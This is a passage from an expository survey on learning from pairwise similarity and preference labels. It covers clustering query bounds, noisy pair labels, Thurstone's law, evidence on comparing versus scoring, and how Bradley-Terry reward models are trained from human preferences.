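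The usual remedy is to collect a few class labels. Hsu and colleagues use images whose class they know to match each position in the list to the class that fits best. If the groups are right, one labeled example per group is enough, so an expert could label ten photographs instead of 50,000. If the groups are only roughly right, a few more labels make up for the errors. With two groups and 10% of items in the wrong one, a single labeled item would give a group the wrong label 10% of the time, but a majority vote of five would do so less than 1% of the time.

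*Efficient Pairwise Difference Learning* (2026) uses examples with named classes throughout. Its classifier only predicts whether two items share a class. To classify a new item, the program compares it with items of known class, called "anchors". It then combines the match scores for each class and picks the class with the highest combined score.

With two classes, it is sometimes possible to tell which is which without labeling any item. In *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data*, Bao, Niu and Sugiyama (2018) train a classifier from pairs of items known to share a class and single items that nobody has judged. One use they suggest is for sensitive questions, since a person who won't state a political opinion may be willing to say whose opinion they share.

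Suppose 70% of people hold opinion A and the rest hold B. Two random people both hold A with probability 0.49, and both hold B with probability 0.09. Among people in matching pairs, the share holding A is therefore 0.49/0.58, or 84%, compared with 70% overall. The algorithm can use this difference to tell the A side from the B side. If the opinions were equally common, the share would be 50% both in matching pairs and overall, so the algorithm couldn't tell the sides apart this way.

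So the classes have to be unequal in size, and the researcher has to know the exact shares or at least which class is larger. Without this, the method can still separate the classes, but it can't identify which one is positive. The pairs that Tate and colleagues use don't have this problem, because one of their two answers indicates which item is more likely to be positive.

The method of Bao and colleagues becomes less reliable as the classes approach equal size. Their bound on the error is roughly four times as large when the larger class has 55% of the items as when it has 70%. Even at 70%, with 500 matching pairs and 500 unjudged items, the version that did better on most of the twelve datasets was right between 68% and 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. On three datasets it scored below the 70% one would get by putting every item in the larger class.

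*Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* (2022) proves a closer connection between matching and classifying, again for two classes. Consider a classifier that puts 10% of items in the wrong group. Its prediction about a random pair is wrong when exactly one of the two items is in the wrong group, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. When both are, the errors cancel. The theorem reverses this calculation:

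class error = ½ − ½√(1 − 2 × pair error),

where the class error assumes that we have given the two groups the right names. In words, the classifier that is best at predicting matches also draws the best boundary between the two classes. This holds even when the classes are the same size, although pair labels then give no clue to the names.

The paper also compares the two kinds of training data on five datasets. Classifiers trained on 100 pairs had error rates 5 to 21 percentage points higher than classifiers trained on a class-labelled sample of the corresponding size. With 1,000 pairs, the difference was at most 1.7 points. The classifiers were simple and had only two classes, which is the easiest case for pairs.

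### How many questions

With two equally common classes, naming an item's class carries one bit of information, and so does saying whether a random pair of items belongs to the same class. With ten equally common classes, a name carries 3.32 bits and an answer about a random pair carries 0.47 on average, so even in principle it takes about seven such answers to replace one name. A "same" answer carries as much information as a name, but only one pair in ten produces it, and a "different" answer carries only 0.15 bits.

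A researcher can do better by choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. Keep one example of each group found so far, and compare each new item with these examples until one matches. If none does, the item starts a new group. Sorting n items into K groups in this way takes on the order of nK questions. *Tight query complexity bounds for learning graph partitions* (2021) gives the exact number for the worst case, when K is known and all answers are correct:

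(K − 1)n − K(K − 1)/2.

For 1,000 items in ten groups, this takes at most 8,955 questions, plus 990 more if nobody knows the number of groups in advance. If the groups are equally common, most items need fewer questions, and the average is about 5.4 per item.

Choosing pairs more cleverly cannot improve much on the worst case. Mazumdar and Saha (2016) give a short argument for this in *Clustering via Crowdsourcing*. Suppose we have compared a new item with examples from all but two of the groups, and every answer was "different". The item could still belong to either remaining group, so we have to ask again.

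They also show how to get below this limit when software can give a rough similarity score for each pair. Their example is a database in which "JFK Airport" and "Kennedy Airport, NY" are the same place, but "John F. Kennedy Memorial Plaza" is not. Even if the scores are unreliable for any single pair, together they can reduce the number of questions from the order of nK to the order of K², multiplied by a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on how informative the scores are, so the number of items hardly matters.

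Choosing questions one at a time is slow, because each has to wait for the answer to the last. A researcher could instead send out all the questions at once. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) shows that this takes only n − 1 questions with two groups, but that with four or more it can take every possible pair except one. For our 1,000 items that is 499,499 questions. So many can be needed because some groups may be very small, and an item's only match may be in a pair that nobody asked about.

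A few rounds are a good compromise. In *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities*, Black, Mazumdar and Saha (2025) calculate how the number of questions falls as rounds are added. Ignoring constant factors, sorting 1,000 items into ten groups takes about 46,000 questions in two rounds, 19,000 in three, and 10,000 with no limit on rounds. Earlier methods needed K − 1 rounds for K groups to bring the number of questions down to the lowest possible order.

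All these counts assume correct answers. Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi allow for mistakes, since their procedure repeats each question until the answer is clear. Let p be the chance that a worker says "same" about a matching pair, and q the chance that a worker says it about a pair that differs. Their procedure needs at most on the order of

(nK/Δ²) × log(n log(1/Δ))

answers, where Δ is proportional to the smaller of p − ½ and ½ − q. It measures how much better the workers are than a coin toss. If workers are wrong 20% of the time the margin is 0.3, and if they are wrong 40% of the time it is 0.1. Because the formula squares the margin, the less accurate workers have to give about nine times as many answers.

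This guarantee depends on workers making their mistakes independently. Mazumdar and Saha, in *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017), instead assume that repeating a question always brings the same answer, right or wrong. They find that the number of questions depends on the error rate in much the same way, but the extra questions have to be about different pairs. If we can't trust the answer about a new dog and one particular pug, we compare the dog with other pugs. This fails for very small groups, because a dog with only one match gives us only one chance to find it.

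### Wrong pairs and wrong labels

*Learning from Noisy Similar and Dissimilar Data* (Dan, Bao and Sugiyama, 2020) distinguishes two ways a pair label can be wrong. In *pairing corruption*, someone misjudges the pair, such as a crowd worker who looks at two poodles and answers "different". In *labeling corruption*, an item already has the wrong class label before the pair is formed. The paper's example is a survey in which some people lie about themselves, and a moderator then converts the replies into similarity labels to protect their privacy. Even though the moderator makes no mistakes, if 20% of the replies to a yes-or-no question are false, 32% of the pair labels will be wrong.

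The difference matters most when the same item appears in many pairs. If workers misjudge pairs independently and one of them says a poodle differs from the other poodles, most other answers will still match it with them, so the mistake is easy to spot. If the poodle is recorded as a terrier, it will match the terriers and differ from the poodles in nearly every pair. These answers are consistent, so collecting more of them only makes the wrong label look more certain. The judge who matches by naming each dog makes the same kind of mistake if they give a dog the same wrong name each time.

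Dan and colleagues also find that labeling errors can do more damage when their rates differ between matching and differing pairs, even if there are fewer errors overall. On a dataset in which 24% of items are positive, training on clean pairs gave 83.0% accuracy. When 30% of both the "same" and the "different" labels were wrong, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. But when 10% of the matching pairs and 20% of the differing pairs had the wrong label, it fell to 75.9%, about what one would get by calling everything negative.

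They prove that equal error rates don't move the best dividing line between the classes, but unequal rates do. In this example, their formula implies that the classifier should call an item positive only when the probability exceeds 64%, instead of 50%. Weighting the two kinds of answers differently corrects for this and brought accuracy back to 82.4%, but the researcher has to know or estimate both error rates. The rates can be very unequal in practice. For instance, the earlier judge who matched five breeds by naming them was wrong about 35% of matching pairs and 9% of differing ones.

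With many classes, pair labels can have a low overall error rate even when many matching pairs are mislabeled. *Class2Simi* (2020) deliberately converts noisy class labels into pair labels because this lowers the overall error rate. For example, if 20% of class labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over ten classes, only 7% of pair labels are wrong, but the error rate is 36% for matching pairs and 4% for the others. *Class2Simi* acknowledges that matching pairs become noisier and still counts the lower overall rate as an advantage. Since the rare "same" answers carry so much of the information, the overall rate is a poor guide to how much the noise will impair learning.

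Nguyen and colleagues measured how much wrong pair labels can reduce a network's accuracy. In a setup called labeling corruption, they trained classifiers to stand in for imperfect judges and formed pair labels from the classifiers' guesses about CIFAR-10 images. When 4.9%, 8.7% and 10.9% of the pair labels were wrong, a network trained with the loss of Hsu and colleagues was right 86%, 76% and 68% of the time, respectively.

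If wrong guesses are spread evenly, those error rates correspond to judges who name about 87%, 75% and 67% of images correctly. The trained networks were about as accurate as their judges, which suggests that they had learned the judges' mistakes. At the highest noise level, they were less accurate than k-means, which reached 78% without using any of the judges' answers.

Nguyen and colleagues reduce the damage by estimating, while training the network, how often the judge mistakes one class for another. Among the solutions that fit the answers, they prefer those in which the classes are spread far apart. At the highest noise level, this raised accuracy from 68% to 82%. The correction is possible because the image features separate some classes that the judge confused. If the features didn't separate those classes either, the correction would have less information to use.

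### When pairs are worth their number

With real workers, the procedure of Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi used 15,160 same-or-different answers to sort 125 bird photographs into 20 groups, or about 121 answers per photograph. If every answer had been correct, it would have needed at most 2,290. A reliable birdwatcher could name each bird with one answer, so comparing pairs saves money here only if one name from the birdwatcher costs more than 121 pair answers.

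For the 473 dogs of three breeds, the adaptive procedure used 43,572 answers, or 92 per photograph. The earlier study by Vinayak and Hassibi, which chose its pairs at random, produced groups much closer to the true breeds with 17,626 answers, or 37 per photograph. On the birds, the adaptive procedure did better. With almost the same number of answers about random pairs, the best method identified only 11 groups. Random pairs work well when groups are large, because each item then has many possible matches. With three to ten photographs of each species, a bird photograph has at most nine true matches, and wrong "same" answers can easily outnumber them. Even one answer about every possible pair was enough to identify only 6 groups.

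Good image features can reduce the number of answers needed much further. Nguyen and colleagues collected 8,994 pair answers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for 10,000 photographs in ten classes, less than one answer per photograph. Although 23% of the answers were wrong, their method put 95% of the photographs in the right class, compared with 84% for k-means. This is the strongest result for pairs among these studies, but they compared their method with other ways of grouping images, not with asking people to name the classes. The same features would also reduce the number of class labels that a classifier needs, perhaps to a few hundred.

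If workers can learn the list of categories in a few minutes, asking them for category names will usually be cheaper than asking them to compare pairs, especially when there are many categories. Comparing pairs takes more questions, but it is worthwhile when names are very expensive or impossible to get. This can happen when there is no list of categories yet, when people refuse to reveal their own category, or when the few experts have time to name only one example from each finished group. The fewest pairs are needed when there are few groups, or when software can already suggest which items are likely to match.

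## Whether "which is better" is easier than giving a score

Step three of the argument was that ordering is easier than scoring. The experiments on dogs, birds and films can't settle this, because people in them were matching items rather than ordering them. Studies of ordering have often asked people both to compare and to score the same items.

### What ordering asks of a judge

A judge matching two dogs has to know which differences matter, but a judge ordering them also has to know which dog each difference favors and how much each one counts when they conflict. Even "bigger" can be unclear, since an Irish wolfhound is taller than a mastiff but usually lighter. "Better" is much less clear, because judges who agree on every fact about the two chocolate answers may still weigh accuracy and tone differently.

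If the standard shifts from pair to pair, the judge's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose answer A is more accurate than B, B is clearer than C, and C is friendlier than A. A judge who goes by the most striking difference each time will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

Tate and colleagues gave a learning algorithm both kinds of answer about the same pairs, and their experiments help to show what each kind leaves out. Suppose the chances that the left and right items are positive are 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair, 0.9 and 0.2 in a second, and 0.3 and 0.2 in a third. The ordering is the same in all three, because the left item is always more likely to be positive. The similarity labels would most likely be "same", "different" and "same". They set the second pair apart but don't distinguish the first, where both items are probably positive,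 from the third, where both are probably negative. When a pair is labelled "different", having both answers is almost as good as having two class labels, because the item more likely to be positive usually is the positive one.

Adding orderings to similarity labels also helped the classifier rank items. On seven of the eight datasets, it became more likely to score a random positive item above a random negative one. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, that probability rose from 0.73 to 0.93.

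Neither matching nor ordering requires the judge to place a single item on a fixed scale or decide where a cut-off lies. Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, explain why this could help. Three judges might all think that the first of two answers is more helpful than the second. A lenient judge would label both "helpful", a strict judge would label neither "helpful", and a third would label only the first "helpful". Their class labels would conflict, but they would all give the same ordering.

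Matching, or asking whether the two answers belong to the same category, helps less here because these judges would still disagree. The lenient and strict judges would say "same" and the third would say "different". Feng and colleagues point out that similarity labels are hard to collect accurately when either item is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Ordering the answers doesn't require a cut-off, so it could be easier than scoring even for judges who are bad at matching.

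### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to get a scale from such answers. In the simplest version, each item has a fixed quality w, but a judge's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. The judge prefers whichever item makes the better impression at the time. The probability of preferring item i to item j is then

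P(i preferred to j) = Φ((wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ),

where σ is the amount of noise in a comparison and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If judges prefer answer A to answer B 84% of the time, A is one σ better than B. If they prefer B to C 69% of the time, B is half a σ better than C. A should then be 1.5σ better than C, and judges should prefer it about 93% of the time. Nobody has given a number, but we can work out the distances from how often the judges disagree. This only works if they disagree sometimes. If everyone prefers A to B, all we learn is that the distance is large. Adding ten to every w also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no zero. (The Bradley-Terry model, which is more common in training AI systems, uses a slightly different curve.)

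The law's formula turns comparisons into a scale, whether or not people found them easy to make. It doesn't describe effort or ratings, so it isn't evidence that comparing is easier, though people sometimes cite it that way. For example, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparative Separation* that, according to the law, comparisons are less of a mental burden than ratings.

The law can describe a judge for whom comparing has no advantage. Suppose a judge's impression of each item has an error with standard deviation s. When asked for a score, the judge reports the impression. When asked to compare, the judge forms an impression of each item and picks the item with the higher one. The errors in the two impressions combine, so the noise in the comparison is √2 × s, and the judge reports only the direction of the difference, not its size. When there are many items of nearly equal quality,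 estimates based on n comparisons have about π/2, or 1.57, times the average squared error of estimates based on n scores, so it would be better to ask this judge for scores.

Comparing therefore has to avoid some of the error in scoring. People might notice finer differences when they see two items together, or they might have trouble turning an impression into a number. The experiments with tones suggest that both happen, since listeners could hear differences between far more pitches than they could identify by number. For comparing to do better than scoring in the calculation above, its noise has to be at least a fifth lower than √2 × s.

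### Eye doctors who agree on the order but not the diagnosis

Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of babies born early, in which the blood vessels of the retina grow abnormally. Doctors label the vessels normal, pre-plus or plus, based on how wide and twisted they are. Plus disease is one of the main reasons for treatment. According to *Does field of view matter?*, the international classification defines pre-plus vessels as abnormal but not meeting the criteria for plus. Each doctor therefore has to decide how abnormal the vessels must be to count as plus.

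In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues asked six experts to classify images and also to compare them in pairs. Each expert had at least ten years of clinical experience with the disease and at least five publications on it. The researchers ranked the images separately from each expert's comparisons using the Elo method, best known from chess, which raises an image's rating when it wins a comparison and lowers it when it loses.

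On a set of 34 images, the experts agreed poorly about the three categories. The mean weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.27 (range 0.06 to 0.63). Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighted version counts a disagreement between normal and plus as worse than one between neighbouring categories. The experts' rankings were much more alike, with a mean correlation of 0.84 (range 0.74 to 0.93). On a larger set of 100 images, the rankings of expert and non-expert graders had a mean correlation of 0.97. Two of the graders in the study were not physicians.

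Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues conclude that experts see the disease as a continuum and agree about relative severity, even though they classify it differently. *SmartPlus* supports this explanation. Its four experts had weighted kappas between 0.42 and 0.63, and it attributes their disagreement partly to different cut-offs.

Kappa and correlation measure different things, so the figures of 0.84 for ordering and 0.27 for classifying don't show that ordering is three times as reliable. Kappa falls when one doctor is stricter than another, while correlation is mostly unaffected.

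Suppose two doctors agree exactly on the order of severity of 30 images. The first calls the mildest ten normal, the next ten pre-plus and the worst ten plus. The second calls the mildest 20 normal, the next eight pre-plus and the worst two plus. They put only 12 images in the same category, and their weighted kappa is 0.34 if each step between categories counts equally. But if we number the categories from 1 to 3, the same labels have a correlation of 0.80. The gap between kappa and correlation is almost as large as the one in the study, even though neither doctor compared pairs of images.

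A later study, *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), reports both statistics for real doctors. In it, 34 experts classified 30 photographs for plus disease, with a mean weighted kappa of 0.67 and a mean correlation of 0.88. According to its description of the methods, both figures come from the class labels, though this is slightly uncertain because the experts also compared the photographs and the results mention "image comparison". If both figures do come from the labels, changing the statistic alone raised the figure from 0.67 to 0.88. A fairer test of the 2016 result would correlate the six experts' class labels with one another and compare that figure with 0.84.

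The rankings also averaged out some of each expert's mistakes, because an image's place among 34 can depend on as many as 33 comparisons, while a class label comes from one decision. Even so, when the researchers averaged the class labels of all the experts, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.92 with the order from the comparisons, so the labels evidently contained most of the same information about severity. With several experts available, averaging their labels may produce nearly as good a ranking with much less work.

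The study is still good evidence that doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can largely agree about which eye is worse. This agreement is useful for following a disease over time or training software to measure it. The i-ROP image analysis system produced severity scores with a correlation of 0.86 in the same study. But a doctor can't decide from a ranking alone which babies to treat. The worst eye in a healthy group may need no treatment, so someone still has to choose the cut-off that the experts disagreed about.

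### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both formats with workers on Mechanical Turk. They ran seven tasks with 100 workers each, and randomly assigned every worker either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. To measure errors the same way for both formats, they turned the scores into orderings by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher score, and counted a tie as half an error.

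| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
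| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct score, so for these two tasks the error rates measure how often the workers disagreed with one another. The error rate was lower for comparing in every task. The hypothetical judge who compares by scoring both items would have had the same error rate in both columns, so these workers were not comparing that way. Comparing was also faster, but the times are for whole tasks, and a worker who sees items in pairs may give fewer answers than one who scores each item.

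The size of the advantage varied greatly. Many Americans can tell that New York is farther from Los Angeles than from Boston without having much idea how many miles apart the cities are. Workers who gave distances in numbers ordered them only slightly better than a coin toss, while those who compared them directly were right 83% of the time. Counting spelling mistakes is different, because a worker who doesn't notice a mistake will miss it in either format. Comparing lowered the error rate on that task only from 46% to 40%. Comparing seems to help most when people know something about the items but lack a good scale for expressing it, and much less when they lack the knowledge.

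Fewer errors per answer are not enough to make comparing the better choice, because a comparison gives at most one bit of information and a score can give more. Shah and colleagues work out when the lower noise makes up for this. Suppose we collect n answers about d items. Let σ_c be the noise in a score and σ_o the noise in a comparison under Thurstone's law. In the worst case, the best method of estimating quality from scores has an average squared error per item of

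dσ_c²/n.

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the error is at most

(5/κ²) × dσ_o²/n, where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)),

and B limits how far any item's quality can be from the average. Comparing is therefore certain to be better when

σ_o < κσ_c/√5.

Since κ is at most 1/4, this requires the noise in comparisons to be less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. The corresponding lower limit guarantees that scoring is better only when comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as scores. Between these two ratios, the limits don't determine which method is better. For items of nearly equal quality, the break-even point in the earlier calculation is σ_o = 1.13σ_c, so comparisons can be better even when their noise is well above a ninth of the noise in scores.

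The number of items and the number of answers affect both formulas in the same way, so the choice between comparing and scoring depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, and collecting more data won't change which is better. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) extend this result to a wider class of models that includes Bradley-Terry. The 2014 paper's practical advice is to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise.

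The researchers tried this on three of their tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each format and estimated the items' qualities from the workers' answers. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores did slightly better, with 0.350 against 0.358, although comparisons still put the paragraphs in a better order. The researchers calculated these errors after rescaling both sets of estimates to the correct range. Comparisons need this rescaling to estimate how many mistakes a paragraph contains, rather than just which paragraph has more.

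### When scores and comparisons disagree

So far, scores and comparisons have measured the same thing with different amounts of noise. With chatbot answers, they may also lead people to judge different things. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to rate individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to say which of two answers was better or whether they were equal. The comparison agreed with the difference in ratings for only about 41% of 500 pairs.

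Most of the other pairs were not outright contradictions:

| Ratings and comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result, including ties in both | 40.6% |
| Ratings tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Comparison tied, but the ratings differed | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same 66% of the time, which is better than chance but not by much.

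Part of this may be disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one annotator's comparison agreed with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table above agree 63.1% of the time, so the two formats disagree about as much as people using the same format do. The answers were also close in quality. About 80% had ratings above the middle of the scale, and many had the maximum of 7, which leaves little room to show that one good answer is better than another.

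The annotators' explanations suggest that the format also affects which qualities they reward. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the second because it contained more information and the first was dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the second down for being dense and not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also describe a case in which the denser answer received higher ratings, while annotators who compared the answers cared more about accuracy. So it isn't clear that either format consistently leads people to reward the right qualities.

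The choice of format also affected which AI system seemed better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. People judged the chosen answers against those of a stronger model. When they judged by comparing, the chatbot's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and to 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When they judged by rating, the win rate rose by 5 points with the first and 4.3 with the second. Comparison data had a clear advantage only when people also evaluated the results by comparing.

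### Translations and school essays

In 2017, the annual Conference on Machine Translation switched from comparisons to scores. It had previously asked people to rank several translations of the same sentence. Under the new method, *direct assessment*, a person sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100. The organisers had tried both methods the year before, and the two produced very similar rankings of translation systems.

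Direct assessment corrects for strict and lenient judges. The organisers subtract each judge's average score and divide by how much that judge's scores vary, so a 60 from a strict judge can count for more than an 80 from a lenient one. If each judge scores many translations, this removes one of the main problems that comparing is supposed to solve. The number of judgements also grows only in proportion to the number of systems, while the number of possible pairs grows much faster. The scores also give some idea of how good a translation is in itself.

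The question isn't settled in translation either. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked errors in two translations of the same text side by side. They agreed with one another more than when they marked each translation alone. This method keeps the detailed assessment and adds a comparison, so it may combine some of the advantages of both.

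In education, *comparative judgement* means that teachers decide which of two pieces of work, such as essays, is better, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into marks. Supporters say that people are better at comparing than at marking. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) reply in *Critiquing the Rationales for Using Comparative Judgement* that the literature treats the psychology behind this claim superficially and needs to make a better case for it. People can hear which of two tones is higher, but this doesn't show that they can reliably choose the better of two essays, because a teacher has to weigh an essay's many qualities against one another.

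High reliability figures can also be misleading. Some systems save work by pairing essays that have done about equally well so far. Tom Bramley's simulations in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) showed that this can make judgements look more consistent than they are, even when the simulated judges answer at random. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other lucky winners, so it has little chance to lose to lower-ranked essays. This spreads the essays along a scale, and the usual reliability statistic counts that spread as real differences in quality. A safer check is to have two separate groups of teachers judge the same essays and compare the results.

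### What model judges add

Several recent studies compare the two formats using language models as judges. Their results may not hold for people, but they make it easier to see where information gets lost.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models judge qualities of political texts, such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. When asked for a score from 1 to 9, the models used a few numbers far too often, and one model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons produced better measurements than these scores.

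The advantage of comparisons disappeared when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives a 6 a probability of 60%, a 7 a probability of 30% and an 8 a probability of 10%, the weighted score is 6.5, although the model would normally answer "6". With five examples in the instructions, weighted scores did about as well as comparisons or better. For the advertisements, one large model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for its comparisons. The human ranking came from comparisons, so the test did not favour scores. The models' judgements were apparently finer than a single whole number could express. We can't read such probabilities from a person, and Licht and colleagues note that human coders do benefit from comparing.

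Comparing two answers can recover much of the information lost when they get the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model gave tied scores to 3,662 pairs of answers in which one was better by the reference standard. When asked to compare the two answers, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

But a judge can pick a winner even when there is no real difference between the answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on pairs of answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The models still picked winners, but often picked a different one when asked again. People may also pick inconsistently when they have to choose between two nearly equal answers, which could explain some of the pairs in Bansal and colleagues' data that had tied ratings but a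 winner in the comparison. Offering an "equal" option and asking more than once both help.

Comparing with a common reference can also help judges agree. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) used two models to judge whether replies to people's personal problems took the same approach as a human reply (for example, comforting the person or challenging them). When each model scored the replies separately, the two models agreed 75% of the time about which of two replies was closer to the human one. When they compared each reply directly with the human one, they agreed 88% of the time, though this agreement doesn't show that their judgments were accurate.

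### A gain that has nothing to do with ease

Training on pairs can work better than training on scores even when no person makes the comparisons. In *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks*, Bain, Rashidi and Chrastil (2026) trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, using 100 photographs of people whose ages were known. When they trained it directly on the ages, it was wrong by 22.6 years on average, because it guessed nearly the same age for everyone. They then used the same ages to form pairs and trained the network to predict which person was older. The average error fell to 13.9 years.

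This method works whether or not people find comparing easier. A hundred photographs form 4,950 pairs, which gave the network many more examples to learn from, but the pairs added no information about anyone's age. The known ages also provided the scale, since the program estimates the age of a new face by comparing it with faces of known age and finding the age at which "older" and "younger" are equally likely.

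Licht and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained smaller models on human comparisons. Training directly on the pairs needed less data than turning the same comparisons into scores and training on those. Both methods used the same human answers, so if a reward model trained on comparisons does better than one trained on scores, the reason may be how the network learns rather than the accuracy of the comparisons.

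Pairs can also be statistically less efficient. Xi and colleagues found that testing whether a classifier makes errors equally often for two groups of people takes twice as many pairs as individually labelled items to reach the same statistical power. They consider the extra answers worthwhile because comparing is less of a burden, but they did not measure the burden. Comparing would save work in this case only if judging a pair took less than half as much effort as labelling one item.

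## How preferences become a reward model

Suppose a judge reads the two chocolate answers and clicks on the one that advises ringing a vet. The click records only which answer the judge preferred. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model to turn such clicks into a reward model's scores.

### From a click to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single score, r, instead of the next word. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

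P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If the vet answer A scores 1.2 and the reassuring answer B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. Training compares this prediction with the actual click, using the same kind of loss as for similarity labels:

loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser).

If the judge chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the judge chooses B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a larger change when the choice was less expected. Choosing A widens the difference between the scores with a strength of 0.31, while choosing B narrows it with a strength of 0.69. If 69% of judges choose A, these effects balance and the difference settles at 0.8.

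The size of the difference in reward therefore reflects how much judges agree, not how much the choice matters. A clumsy sentence that every judge notices can produce a larger difference than a dangerous dose that a third of them miss.

Judges also make mistakes, even when one answer is far better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%. They counted a judgment that two clips were equal as half a win for each.

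Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the whole process for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers per prompt, with prompts taken from a set of 33,000. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these are far from independent judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they processed the pairs from each ranking together.

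In the last stage, the system practised on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model scored each answer. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score when the system drifted too far from the version that imitated the contractors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the penalty stops the system from producing outputs too different from those the reward model has seen.

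### Scores for answers that nobody has compared

Statisticians first used the Bradley-Terry model where the same competitors meet repeatedly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a modern example, a website where people compare chatbots. The site collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. But an answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to score each answer separately, because doing so for N answers takes at least on the order of N log N random comparisons, and N answers that each appear once give only N/2.

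The reward model instead predicts a score from features of the text, much as a sports analyst might predict a new team's results from its players. A judge's choice of one answer that recommends a vet can then affect the scores of other answers that do the same. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way can recover the true differences in score, given enough comparisons. The proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true score varies smoothly with the features. Like Thurstone's law, it also requires pairs close enough in quality for judges to disagree sometimes.

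However, close pairs are harder to judge, and a reward model may learn little from easy ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns about data in which every rejected answer is obviously bad. From such data, a reward model could learn which format people like, or when to refuse a request, without learning anything about subtle differences in truthfulness.

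The formula also assumes that each answer has one true score. In the version Sun and colleagues spell out, annotators differ only in personal biases, which vary at random around that score. A 69% preference for A could mean either that 69% of people would always choose A or that each person would choose A 69% of the time. The reward model gives the same score in both cases, although in the first case almost a third of people always prefer the other answer.

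### The missing zero

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scale has no fixed zero, just as in Thurstone's law. Since judges normally compare two answers to the same prompt, we can add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing any predictions.

Suppose a chatbot gives two good answers to one question and two harmful answers to another. One reward model scores the good answers 7 and 6 and the harmful ones −6 and −7. A second scores both pairs 7 and 6. Both models give the better answer in each pair a 73% chance of being preferred, even though the second scores the harmful answers as highly as the good ones. More comparisons within each question therefore can't show which reward model is right.

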